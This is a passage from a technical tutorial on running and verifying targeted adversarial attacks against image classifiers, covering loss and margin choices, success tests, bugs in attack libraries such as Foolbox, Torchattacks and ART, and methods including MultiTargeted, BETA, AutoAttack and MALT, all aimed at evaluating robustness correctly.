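| | Targeted loss L | Lowest possible T | Highest possible T | Actual T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.868 | −0.323 | 0.776 | −0.174 |
| B | 1.204 | −0.847 | 0.251 | 0.182 |

Both ranges include zero, because both losses lie between the thresholds. The width of the range is ln(K − 1) for any loss. It is zero for two classes, 1.10 for four and 6.91 for 1,000. A very low loss still guarantees a clear lead, since T is at least 4.6 when L = 0.01, for any number of classes.

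Rearranging the inequality gives the range of possible losses for a known margin. On ImageNet, a target that leads its closest rival by 5 logits can have a loss anywhere from 0.007 to 2.05. At the upper end, the target's probability is only 0.13 because the rest is spread across the other 999 classes. An evaluator who judged the attack by that loss would consider the result undecided, although the target's logit is far above any other.

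The same inequality bounds U if L is the cross-entropy on the true class and −U replaces T. At A that loss is 2.996, so U is between 1.85 and 2.94. The actual value is 2.303.

The untargeted cross-entropy minus the targeted one is ln p_t − ln p_y, which equals z_t − z_y, or P. This difference is 2.996 − 0.868 = 2.128 at A and 1.609 − 1.204 = 0.405 at B. A program that records both losses can therefore compute P, but it can't recover T from them when there are more than two classes.

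*You Only Query Once* (Willmott, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference as the loss for a targeted black-box attack. The attack looks for a single pattern that pushes any image towards the target, and it sends each training image to the classifier only once or twice. The paper adds that an attacker who doesn't know the true label can replace it with the highest-scoring class other than the target. That substitution turns P into T, whose sign, unlike P's, does confirm a targeted success.

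### Margins divided by a spread of logits

A margin's size depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of them by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes U, P and T ten times as large. Scaling up the logits can also make a cross-entropy attack fail, because the gradient vanishes. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* demonstrates this on a defended CIFAR-10 model. On the original logits, almost all gradient entries were zero and PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant showed much more accurately how weak the model was.

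The margin can also be computed from probabilities. Xie and colleagues propose the highest wrong-class probability minus p_y, which is 0.45 at A and 0.10 at B. This margin can't exceed 1, but its size still changes when the logits are rescaled. It always has the same sign as U, so it reveals no more about the target.

The difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR, removes the scale altogether. Write z_(1) for the highest logit, z_(2) for the next highest and so on. Then

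DLR = U / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Adding a constant to every logit or multiplying them all by a positive number leaves the DLR loss unchanged. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and is positive only when the classifier is wrong. While the true class still leads, the loss is higher when the runner-up is close behind it and, because of the denominator, when the third class is well below. The search therefore concentrates on one rival class.

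The targeted form, from the same paper, is

targeted DLR = P / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

Without the new denominator, the loss could become constant. If the target ranked first and the true class third, P would equal z_(1) − z_(3), and the ratio would be exactly 1 however the logits moved. Averaging the third and fourth logits prevents this but requires at least four classes.

The numerator of the targeted DLR is P, so a positive value means only that the target outscores the true class. Rony and colleagues point out that the value gives "no guarantee" about which class the classifier predicts. A negative value rules out the target, since T can't exceed P, but a positive value of any size doesn't show whether the classifier predicts the target. The targeted DLR is 0.83 at A, where the attack has failed, but only 0.05 with logits of 2.1 for truck, 2.0 for cat and 0 for the other two classes,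 where the attack has succeeded.

Their corrected version replaces the true class by the target's strongest rival and reverses the sign:

tDLR⁺ = ((max over i ≠ t of z_i) − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

This is −T divided by the same denominator, so it is negative only when the target wins.

| | DLR | Targeted DLR | tDLR⁺ | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.07 | no |
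| B | 2.22 | 1.38 | −0.62 | yes |

The original form does no harm when an attacker targets one class after another but will accept any error, because a positive P guarantees a positive U. Rony and colleagues needed the correction because their attack uses the sign of the loss to guide its search for the smallest change that makes the loss negative. The attack raises the weight on misclassification while the loss is positive and lowers it once the loss is negative. With P in the numerator and only the sign reversed, the loss at A would be −0.83, so the attack would turn to shrinking the change as if it had succeeded, even though the classifier still output dog.

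## Running the search and confirming the result

A targeted attack needs a loss to optimize and a test for success, and a program can compute both from the same logits. The version of PGD below lowers the targeted cross-entropy and checks the targeted margin T at every step.

```
given: image x, true class y, target t, budget ε, step size α, number of steps n
stop with an error if t = y, or if the classifier does not predict y on x
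x′ ← random point within the budget
kept ← nothing
for i = 0, 1, ..., n:
    compute the logits z at x′
    T ← z_t − (highest z_k with k ≠ t)
    if T > 0 and x′ is preferable to kept:  kept ← x′
    if i < n:
        g ← gradient of −ln p_t with respect to x′
        x′ ← Proj(x′ − α · sign(g))
return kept, or "failure" if kept is still nothing
```

The program uses the cross-entropy only to choose where the search goes next, and T only to decide what to keep. The test adds almost no computation, because computing the loss already requires the logits. The loop runs n + 1 times but takes only n steps, so it also tests the image that the last step produces. A loop that tested before each step and ended after the last one would miss it.

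### Which success to keep

The pseudocode leaves open what "preferable" means. Suppose an attack on the cat photograph targets the class ship with an L2 budget of 2.5, so each step follows the gradient scaled to a fixed length instead of the gradient's sign. Suppose also that the search passes through these invented outputs.

| Step | cat | dog | truck | ship | Targeted loss | T | L2 change | Prediction |
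|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 2.81 | −2.20 | 1.60 | dog |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 2.10 | ship |
| 14 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 1.95 | ship |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.71 | 2.40 | ship |

If the attack first succeeds at step 9, a program that keeps the first success can stop there and skip the remaining steps. Stopping early suits black-box attacks, which try to use few queries, and Square Attack does this.

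Step 14 has the smallest change. An attack meant to find the smallest change that fools a classifier should save this image and continue searching. The augmented Lagrangian attack of Rony and colleagues does this, and returns the adversarial image closest to the original among those it visited.

Step 20 is the most confident success, with the largest T, so it is the best choice if the image must later survive compression or fool a second model. In an example from *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021), the original evaluation of a defence based on JPEG compression ran DeepFool, an attack that looks for a minimal change, on the network without the compression. The resulting images transferred poorly to the full system, which the paper attributes to DeepFool not maximising confidence in the wrong class.

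In their general description, a gradient attack returns the image with the lowest loss among those that fool the model. Without that restriction, a search for an image labelled truck would keep output A (labelled dog) instead of output B (labelled truck), because A has the lower loss.

### Stopping on the wrong test

If the loop stops as soon as the prediction is no longer cat, it ends at step 4 of the run above, when the prediction is dog, although five more steps would have changed the prediction to ship.

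The recorded result then depends on the final check. If it tests whether the classifier predicts ship, the program records a failure and the attack looks weaker than it is. If it tests again whether the prediction differs from cat, the program records a targeted success for an image that the classifier labels dog. Stopping when the target outscores the true class (a positive P) has the same defect, since a third class may still outscore both.

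The mistake is easy to make when adapting an untargeted program. The pseudocode for Square Attack loops while queries remain and the current image "is not adversarial". For the untargeted case, Andriushchenko and colleagues define an adversarial example as one whose predicted class isn't y. They define the targeted goal correctly a few lines later, but a programmer who copied the loop and changed only the loss would get a targeted attack that stops at the first wrong label.

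### How Square Attack's code decides

The public code doesn't have this problem. A blogger's annotated copy of Andriushchenko and colleagues' program computes two numbers for each candidate image. The first is the user-selected loss, which was cross-entropy in their targeted experiments. The second is always a margin. In a targeted run, the program computes the margin for t instead of y and reverses its sign, which gives −T. It keeps attacking only the images for which −T is above zero. A targeted attack therefore counts as successful when T is zero or more, so a tie for first place is enough.

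The program can reject a candidate that passes the test for success, because it accepts a candidate only if its loss is lower than the current image's. It also updates the stored margin only for candidates it accepts. Suppose the current image gives output A, with a loss of 0.868, and a random square produces output B, with a loss of 1.204. B reaches the target, but the program rejects that candidate and continues from the current image.

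This can happen only if both losses are in the undecided range between ln 2 and ln K. That range is wide on ImageNet, but Andriushchenko and colleagues still reached every target in their main L∞ experiment. The search probably wastes some queries.

The version of Square Attack in Torchattacks, a Python library of attacks, avoids this problem. It accepts a candidate if the loss falls or the margin shows a success, so it would keep B. Its default loss is the margin, even in targeted mode, and with that loss the two conditions can't conflict. To use the cross-entropy version, which Andriushchenko and colleagues found more efficient, a user has to select it.

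### Silent success

Some programs have a correct loss and a correct final test but still discard successful images they find during the search. If a search for truck moves from B to A, the loss falls as intended. A program that returns the last image then returns A, which correctly fails the final test, even though the previous image, B, was classified as truck.

Near a boundary, a search with a fixed step size can enter the target's region on one step and leave it on the next.

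Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD attacks in four widely used libraries returned the last image even when only an earlier one was adversarial. They list Foolbox 3.3.3, CleverHans 4.0.0, Torchattacks 3.2.6 and version 1.11.0 of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). They suspected that earlier versions had the same problem and wanted defences tested with these libraries to be retested after a fix.

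AutoAttack has a related fault. It returns the original image when it finds no adversarial one. This is harmless if the evaluator is testing only the model under attack. In a transfer attack, however, the second model then receives the unaltered image, even though an altered image that narrowly failed on the first model might have fooled the second.

Their indicator for the PGD fault, which they call "silent success", is computed from the image the attack returned and the images it visited. It equals 1 if the returned image is not adversarial but at least one visited image is, and 0 otherwise. In a targeted attack, both checks have to use the targeted test. If "adversarial" means only "not cat", the run that went from B to A gets a 0 because the returned image, labelled dog, counts as adversarial, and the indicator misses the lost success at truck.

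The fix is to record the best image found during the search and return that one. Pintor and colleagues suggest doing this in a wrapper around the attack, so the user does not have to edit the library. The wrapper returns the right image whether or not the installed version of the library has the fault.

They measured how often this happened on 100 inputs per model:

| Model | Inputs with a silent success | Still classified correctly | After all fixes |
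|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 23% | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 33% | 32% | 0% |
| MalConv (malware detector) | 12% | 26% | not reported |

The last column overstates what this one fix achieves, because for both image defences Pintor and colleagues also averaged the loss over random perturbations and ran the attack for longer. k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, correctly classified 67 of the 100 images the attack returned, but for 23 of those 67 the attack had already found an image that fooled it. Returning those images instead would have cut accuracy from 67 to 44 percent with no further search. The same calculation gives 14 percent for MalConv.

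It doesn't work for the random transformations, where silent successes outnumber the images still classified correctly. That defence randomly changes its input on every prediction, so two evaluations of the same image can give different results. This probably explains the extra percentage point.

The two image defences have very jagged losses. The attack converged smoothly on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, and the indicator never triggered on either. Silent success therefore seems to matter most for defences that make the search erratic, which are also the most likely to look stronger than they are.

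### Checking the finished input

Once the search has returned an image, a separate program should check it in this order:

1. The target t differs from the true class y.
2. The classifier predicts y on the original input.
3. The altered input is within the perturbation budget.
4. The altered input still exists after rounding and saving in the form in which the attacker will use it.
5. The deployed model, with its own preprocessing and in evaluation mode, predicts t on the saved input.

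The third check has to run again on the saved file, because rounding can enlarge the change.

The first check is necessary even though it looks trivial. For example, TextAttack, a library for attacks on text classifiers, counts a targeted attack as complete if either the predicted class or the true class is the target. The second condition presumably lets the program skip inputs that need no attack, but it also holds when the model predicts some other class. The default target is class 0, so on a data set with ten equally common classes, a tenth of the inputs would meet the goal before the attack changed a word.

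Automatic target selection can cause the same problem. One function in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.utils* module avoids this by drawing random targets that differ from the correct labels. Another picks the second most likely class using the image and the classifier, but not the correct label. If the classifier mistakes a photograph of a dog for a cat and ranks dog second, this function chooses dog, and a successful attack corrects the error. If the user supplies no labels, Torchattacks' Square Attack draws random targets that differ from the predicted class, so it too can choose the true class of a misclassified image.

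The second check removes these cases, along with images that the classifier already gets wrong in the attacker's favour. According to Foolbox's *FAQ* for an older release, the library doesn't run the attack on an image that is already misclassified and returns it as an adversarial example at distance 0. Torchattacks' targeted Square Attack likewise leaves an image unchanged if the classifier already predicts t.

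An error in the second check can distort a comparison. Andriushchenko and colleagues found one in the code for Bandits, a rival black-box attack. The networks required standardised images (with pixel values shifted and rescaled), but the code skipped this step when selecting correctly classified images, so the attack ran on the wrong selection. With the error fixed, Bandits failed on 2.0 percent of images for one ImageNet network under an L∞ budget, compared with the 8.4 percent reported in its own paper.

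The third check is easy to forget for attacks that have no fixed budget. SimBA, another attack in the same comparison, is designed to keep the L2 change small but sets no limit on it. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore measured the change in its finished images and counted only those changed by less than ε.

The fifth check has to use the model that people will use, including every step it applies to its input. Pintor and colleagues ran AutoPGD, the gradient attack in AutoAttack, on a network without its JPEG compression and then gave the resulting images to the full system. The full system still classified 51 or 70 percent of them correctly, depending on the loss. An attack that accounted for the defence's added steps reduced this to about 1 percent. Checking the images only on the network without compression would have counted many as successful that fail against the full system.

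If a user's own model doesn't misclassify an image that Foolbox returned as adversarial, the Foolbox FAQ gives a difference in preprocessing as a likely cause and recommends comparing the model's outputs with those obtained through Foolbox. With any library, it is good practice to check that the two outputs agree on an unaltered image before testing an altered one.

Evaluation mode matters because some layers behave differently during training. Dropout switches off neurons at random, and batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the current batch, which makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in the batch. An attack that succeeds in training mode may therefore fail in evaluation mode.

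### When rounding changes the label

Attack programs usually store pixels as decimal numbers, while an ordinary image file stores whole brightness levels from 0 to 255. A small classifier with two pixels and three classes shows how the difference can undo an attack. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels, in brightness levels, and let the logits be

cat = 1.5 − 0.25(a + b), dog = 1.0, ship = 0.25(a + b) − 0.15

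The original pixel levels are 100 and 200, the target class is ship, and the L∞ budget is 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, or 2.55 levels.

| Image | Pixel levels | cat | dog | ship | T | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 200 | 1.50 | 1.00 | −0.15 | −1.65 | cat |
| Attack's output | 102.4, 202.4 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.05 | ship |
| Rounded to nearest | 102, 202 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.85 | −0.15 | dog |
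| Rounded up | 103, 203 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.35 | ship |

Rounding to the nearest level turns the targeted success into a failure. The image is still an untargeted success, so checking only that the answer isn't cat would miss the problem. Rounding up restores the label ship but changes each pixel by 3 levels, which exceeds the budget. The largest whole-level change within the budget is 2, and changing both pixels by 2 gives the label dog. The attack can succeed on decimal pixels, but no 8-bit image within the same budget gets the label ship.

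A budget that is a whole number of pixel levels, such as 8/255, avoids part of this rounding problem. Square Attack's ImageNet budget of 0.05 is 12.75 levels, and the attack moves most pixels by the full amount. If the original pixels are whole levels, rounding to the nearest level changes them by 13 levels, or 0.051, which is slightly over the limit. Rounding towards the original changes them by 12 levels, which is within the limit, but it removes about 6 percent of the change from every such pixel, and these errors don't cancel out because they all weaken the attack.

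The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has a function, clip_and_round, that rounds an input to a chosen resolution such as 1/255. At each step, a search can round a copy of the image this way and compute T on the copy, while still taking the gradient from the unrounded image. This requires one more run of the classifier per step, but the search then keeps only images that work after rounding.

The way a program saves the image can change it more than rounding does. The annotated copy of Andriushchenko and colleagues' code ends by multiplying the pixels by 255, converting them to bytes and saving a JPEG file, a step the blogger apparently added as a demonstration. The conversion drops the fraction instead of rounding it. The code's comments give a budget of 0.0001, or about a fortieth of a brightness level. If a pixel started at a whole level, an increase of that size disappears, while a decrease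 lowers the pixel by one full level, 39 times the budget. JPEG compression then changes the pixels again. The saved file could easily get a different label from the image the attack found, and it would no longer be within the budget. A lossless format such as PNG at least preserves the rounded values.

### Ties, confidence margins and random models

The loops in both versions of Square Attack accept T = 0. Torchattacks then checks the predicted class, and if the tie resolves to another class, it discards the altered image and returns the original. The annotated copy has no such check in its attack function, so it counts the tie as a success. Requiring T > 0 avoids this difference.

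Ties are also more common than they seem. Many models run in half precision, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 1/64 between 16 and 32. Two logits in that range tie whenever they round to the same multiple.

A lead of 1/64 isn't much safer than a tie, since a different graphics card or batch size can change the last digits of a logit. Evaluators can require T > κ for some positive κ large enough to cover the changes the image will go through. In the two-pixel example, rounding moves each pixel by at most half a level, and each level changes ship's lead over dog by 0.25, so rounding can change that lead by at most 0.25. A T above 0.25 would have guaranteed that ship still beat dog, but the highest T available within the budget was 0.125.

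No such simple calculation gives a useful bound for a deep network, so testing the rounded file is more practical. A required margin is still useful for changes that the evaluator can't reproduce, such as compression by a website. Requiring a margin makes the test stricter than the definition of targeted success, so a paper that does so should state the margin, κ.

If a model makes random choices, getting the answer the attacker wants once is weak evidence that the attack works, and testing every step of the search makes a false success more likely. Suppose the model labels each image in a 100-step run as ship with a probability of 5 percent, independently each time. The chance that at least one step passes the test is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent, but the image the program kept would fail a second test 95 percent of the time.

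The remedy is to run the model again on the finished image, with new random choices that were not used to select it. If the model predicts t on all 20 new runs, the probability of getting t on a single run is at least 0.86, with 95 percent confidence. Raising that bound to 0.95 takes 59 runs without a failure. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly may accept a success rate of 10 percent, but one who has a single attempt needs a higher rate.

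Pintor and colleagues' indicator can reveal a model with random outputs, or one with a very jagged loss, before the attack starts. It samples 100 random points extremely close to an input and measures the average relative difference between the loss at those points and the loss at the input. They treat a difference of 10 percent or more as a warning. The indicator averaged about 2 percent for an ordinary network, 41 percent for k-Winners-Take-All, and 100 percent, its maximum, for the random transformations. For the last two models, they guided the search with the average loss over many random perturbations. This gives the search a better direction but doesn't replace the repeated test at the end.

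### The two tests in library code

Libraries express the two goals differently, which affects the mistakes a user can make. Foolbox (version 2.3.0) has a separate object, called a criterion, for each goal. Misclassification requires the predicted class to differ from the original class, and TargetClass requires it to be the given target. A user must name the target to create a TargetClass criterion.

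The same version also has criteria based on probabilities, which need more care because they can accept inputs that are still classified correctly. OriginalClassProbability accepts an input when the probability of the original class falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, it would accept an output of 0.38 for cat, the original class, and 0.31 for each of two other classes, though the classifier still predicts cat. ConfidentMisclassification accepts an input when the probability of any other class exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, it would accept 0.5 for cat and 0.4 for dog, though the prediction is still cat. A threshold of at least one half prevents this, because a class with a probability above one half must be the prediction, which is also why a cross-entropy below ln 2 settles the prediction.

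MindArmour, a security toolkit for the MindSpore machine-learning framework, implements both tests in one class. In MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.evaluations.attack_evaluation*, a targeted evaluation counts the inputs whose predicted label equals the target label, and an untargeted one counts those whose predicted label differs from the true label. If the user requests a targeted evaluation without target labels, the program stops with an error.

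In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the function compute_success takes the classifier, the original inputs, a list of labels, the altered inputs and a setting called "targeted", which is off by default. The function treats the labels as targets when the setting is on, and the documentation describes them as the correct labels of the originals when it is off. If a user supplies target labels but forgets to turn the setting on, the function applies the untargeted test, and an attack meant to make the classifier return "ship" counts as a success when it returns "dog".

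The function also has no parameter for the budget, so the user has to measure the change separately. Without that check, someone could replace the altered cat with an ordinary photograph of a ship, and compute_success would count it as a successful targeted attack.

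## Targeted searches used to find any error

An evaluator checking whether a classifier makes any mistake within the budget doesn't care which wrong label it gives, but targeting one wrong class at a time can still be the better way to search. The untargeted margin U is the largest of the pairwise margins P, so the highest U within the budget equals the highest P that any wrong class reaches there. The evaluator can therefore replace the single search that raises U with K − 1 searches, each raising P for one wrong class, and keep the best result.

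When an evaluator uses a targeted loss to find any error, the success test must stay untargeted, so that a run aimed at class t counts if it ends at any wrong class. Suppose that, for a photograph of a cat, a search aimed at dog stalls while the classifier still predicts cat, and a search aimed at truck ends at output A, which the classifier labels dog. Under the targeted test both runs fail, and the evaluator would record the photograph as safe even though A is an error within the budget.

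### One restart per class

PGD attacks often restart several times from random points, using the same loss each time. In their 2019 paper on surrogate losses, Gowal and colleagues propose an attack called MultiTargeted that changes the loss at each restart. It raises P for a different wrong class each time, so with ten classes, nine restarts cover every wrong class once. The program accepts an image whenever its predicted class differs from y, even if that class is not the current target.

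They explain the advantage with a one-dimensional example, which works as follows with invented numbers. The true class is 0, the budget lets the input change by δ between −1 and 1, and the two pairwise margins are

z_1 − z_0 = δ − 1.5 and z_2 − z_0 = −2δ − 1.5

Class 1 never overtakes class 0, because its margin reaches only −0.5 at the right end. Class 2 overtakes class 0 near the left end, where its margin is 0.5. U is the larger of the two margins, so its graph is a V with its lowest point at δ = 0. If a search that climbs U in small steps starts in the right half, it goes to the right end and stays there, with the prediction still correct. If it starts in the left half, it goes to the left end and finds the error. A random start succeeds half the time, so at least one of two random starts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75 percent.

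MultiTargeted gives each wrong class one of the two restarts. The restart for class 1 may find no error, but the restart for class 2 climbs an objective that is a straight line rising to the left, so it finds the error from any starting point and the attack succeeds 100 percent of the time.

Cross-entropy has the same difficulty as U. With these numbers, its lowest point is at δ = 0.23, so two restarts succeed about 85 percent of the time. In a more extreme example from Gowal and colleagues, few starting points lead to the error, and ordinary search with two restarts succeeds only 25 percent of the time.

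They also tested a million random three-class linear classifiers. Where an error existed, ordinary search with two restarts found it in 96.16 percent of cases. The rate was 92.39 percent when only one of the two wrong classes was reachable and 100 percent when both were. Good classifiers tend to have few reachable wrong classes, so ordinary search does worst on the models that evaluators most want to test.

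Their theorem says that MultiTargeted always finds the optimal attack under three conditions:

- The logits are linear functions of the input throughout the budget.
- The set of allowed inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.
- The attack has at least K − 1 restarts, enough for every wrong class.

Each P is then linear, and a linear function on a convex set has no local maximum below its global one, so a long enough ascent reaches the global maximum from any starting point. U and cross-entropy are convex functions, which can have several separate local maxima. L2 and L∞ budgets satisfy the second condition, but an L0 budget doesn't, because two images that each change a different pixel fit a budget of one pixel, while the image halfway between them changes both.

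Deep networks aren't linear, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Gowal and colleagues expect the method to work best where a network is nearly linear around each image, as adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks tend to be. With equal numbers of gradient steps, they measured these accuracies under attack, where lower means a stronger attack:

| Model | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from Mądry's group | 44.51% | 44.05% |
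| CIFAR-10, trained with a method called TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, from Mądry's group | 88.21% | 88.43% |

The MNIST network is far from linear near its inputs, and attacks on it benefited from using the restarts to try more starting points for a single loss.

On ImageNet, ordinary PGD made a defended network with extra "denoising" layers look more robust than a similar one without them, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

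### The best pairwise margin over all classes

Robey and colleagues show by example that maximising cross-entropy can miss an error, and they propose the Best Targeted Attack (BETA) to fix this. BETA keeps one altered copy of the image for each wrong class. At every step, it moves each copy in the direction that raises P for that copy's class, then projects the copy back into the budget. At the end, it returns the copy with the highest P.

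The method rests on a proposition about P*, the highest value of P over all wrong classes and all changes within the budget. If P* is positive, the image that attains it is an error. If P* is zero or negative, the budget contains no error. The proof is short. On any misclassified image, some wrong class outscores y, so P for that class is positive there and P* must be positive too. (The printed proof skips the case P* = 0, a tie, which the strict test counts as a failed attack.)

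The proposition holds for any classifier, and Robey and colleagues present it as extending the linear result to deep networks. However, the linear theorem guarantees that the search reaches the maximum, while the proposition assumes that the attacker already has the maximum and gives no method for finding it. On a deep network, P can have many local maxima, and a gradient search may stop at any of them.

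A positive P at any point proves that an error exists. But if the highest P a search finds is −0.2, a point it missed might reach 0.1, so ruling out errors requires an upper bound on P from a verifier.

BETA's rule for choosing which copy to return also depends on reaching the true maximum. Suppose the three copies of the cat photograph finish with these invented margins:

| Copy aimed at | P for dog | P for truck | P for ship | Prediction |
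|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | −0.1 | −1.0 | −2.0 | cat |
| truck | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.5 | dog |
| ship | −0.8 | −1.2 | −0.9 | cat |

The rule compares each copy's P for the class it was aimed at. These values are −0.1, −0.3 and −0.9, so the rule returns the copy aimed at dog, which the classifier still labels cat, even though the copy aimed at truck is an error. This couldn't happen if every search found the true maximum, because the search for dog would then have reached at least 0.2. Testing the predicted class of every copy avoids the problem.

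Robey and colleagues compared BETA with AutoAttack on nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers. BETA used 30 steps and one restart, while AutoAttack used four attacks and more steps. AutoAttack reduced accuracy further on every model, but only by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points, and BETA was about five times faster on average.

On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, those gaps amount to 3 to 17 images per model. An error exists for each of these images, so P* is positive and BETA's search missed the maximum. The small gaps are good evidence that BETA is efficient, but they also show that the proposition's guarantee doesn't cover its search. AutoAttack's targeted component, limited to the same 30 steps and one restart, matched BETA on one model and did slightly better on the other eight.

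### AutoAttack's targeted component

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It remains a common benchmark, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. It counts an image as an error if any of its four attacks finds one:

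- AutoPGD with untargeted cross-entropy
- AutoPGD with the targeted difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, whose numerator is P
- the targeted version of FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between y and t
- Square Attack, without a target

The targeted AutoPGD component takes the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image and runs 100 iterations towards each. The step size starts at twice the budget. At scheduled checkpoints, the first after 22 iterations, the program halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss. It also halves it if the best loss hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and the step size didn't change at that checkpoint. After each cut, the search resumes from the best point so far. The user doesn't have to tune the step size because the program adjusts it automatically.

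Torchattacks implements this component as APGDT, which uses the target class in its loss but counts a success whenever the prediction isn't y. It then leaves that image out of the runs for the remaining targets. Its name and description both refer to a targeted attack, but the user can't choose the target, and a success doesn't show that the model predicted any particular target. The number of classes defaults to ten, so an ImageNet user who doesn't change that setting gets nine targets, while one who sets it to 1,000 gets up to 999 runs per image.

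*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) makes the same distinction when it uses RobustBench's AutoAttack results, noting that they measure untargeted robustness.

Croce and Hein justified the targeted version of AutoPGD by comparing it with the untargeted version, using the DLR loss for both. The targeted version left models with lower accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but it also used more computation, with runs towards nine targets against five restarts for the untargeted version. On MNIST, the untargeted version was stronger on six of nine models, which fits the MNIST result from Gowal's group.

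The benefit of adding targets varies greatly between defences. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 56.64 percent under untargeted cross-entropy, 48.41 percent under untargeted DLR and 35.93 percent under targeted DLR, so adding targets lowered accuracy more than changing the loss did. On another, the figures were 89.48, 0.49 and 0.00 percent, so changing the loss caused nearly all of the drop.

### Which classes to try, and what they cost

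Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1 percent of the wrong classes on ImageNet. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) shows two ImageNet photographs on which AutoAttack fails but attacks aimed at the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits succeed.

Their method, MALT, takes the 100 highest-scoring classes and divides each class's logit gap by the length of that gap's gradient. This is the distance formula for linear classifiers, which put ship closer than truck for the cat photograph. MALT then runs AutoPGD towards the nine closest classes. On five ImageNet models, it lowered accuracy by 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. That is one to three images in a test set of 5,000, so the overlooked classes do change the result, but seldom.

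Melamed and colleagues also report that MALT is about five times faster than AutoAttack. By their count, MALT needs at most 1,900 passes through the network per image, and AutoAttack needs at most 9,727. Nine AutoPGD runs alone take 1,800 passes, so the speedup comes from dropping AutoAttack's other three attacks.

A better untargeted search can remove much of the need for separate targets. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) start AutoPGD with a cross-entropy gradient, take a few steps away from whichever class ranks tenth, and then switch to untargeted DLR. On one CIFAR-10 model, this attack left 67.44 percent accuracy after 275 seconds. Targeted AutoPGD left 67.29 percent after 1,938 seconds, and ordinary untargeted DLR left 68.23 percent after 276 seconds. On seven of the eight models they tested with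 a single restart, the new version came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack, and on the eighth it was 0.7 points behind.

### Choosing a target during the attack

Searching separately for each class takes many queries, which a black-box attacker needs to limit. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) chooses one target during the attack. The attack starts with an untargeted loss. After a few iterations, it finds the wrong class with the highest probability and switches to a loss that raises that probability. It keeps that target for the rest of the run but stops at any misclassification.

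The switch is meant to prevent what they call class drift. Untargeted cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability, so successive changes to the image can favour different wrong classes without bringing any of them to the top. They tested this with Square Attack on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with a limit of 15,000 iterations:

| Loss | Without the switch | With the switch |
|---|---|---|
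| Cross-entropy | 85.0% | 98.0% |
| Margin | 98.7% | 98.7% |

The margin loss gains nothing because it already follows the strongest wrong class at every step. (The difference between 98.0 and 98.7 percent is too small to mean much with about 100 images.)

Tariolle and Yger argue that their method is still useful because a margin loss needs logits, which some attacks don't use. But an attack that sees all the probabilities can compute U from their logarithms, which weakens this argument. For Square Attack, using the margin loss from the start is simpler and works just as well.

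The success of a targeted search depends heavily on the choice of target. In a separate ablation, untargeted cross-entropy succeeded on 81 percent of images, but aiming at a random wrong class succeeded on only 53 percent. Aiming from the start at the runner-up class on the unaltered image gave 96 percent, and choosing the target after five iterations gave 99 percent. Most of the benefit therefore comes from picking a class that is already close. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that Square Attack can reach random targets too, with more queries and a larger budget.

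On two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the switch made no significant difference, and neither did targeting from the start the class that an untargeted run had eventually reached. Tariolle and Yger explain that, for almost every image, the attack on the larger network either succeeded within 100 iterations or never succeeded, so a better direction could help on only nine or ten images.

This seems to conflict with the white-box results, where separate targets helped on adversarially trained models, but Tariolle and Yger's test could rule out only a large benefit. They used 50 images per network, so each image counts for two percentage points, and the gains that Gowal's group measured on CIFAR-10 were about half a point.

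### Four pairings of loss and test

The loss and the test can each be targeted or untargeted, which gives four combinations. In all four, the altered image must also be within the budget.

| Loss | Test | What a success proves | What a failure leaves open | When the pairing is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Untargeted | An error exists | The search may have missed one | Looking for any error |
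| Targeted | Untargeted | An error exists, perhaps not t | Other targets may work | Looking for any error, preferably with several targets |
| Targeted | Targeted | The attacker can produce t | The run may have found a different error | Trying to produce t |
| Untargeted | Targeted | The attacker can produce t | The search never aimed at t | Checking whether an existing image happens to get label t |

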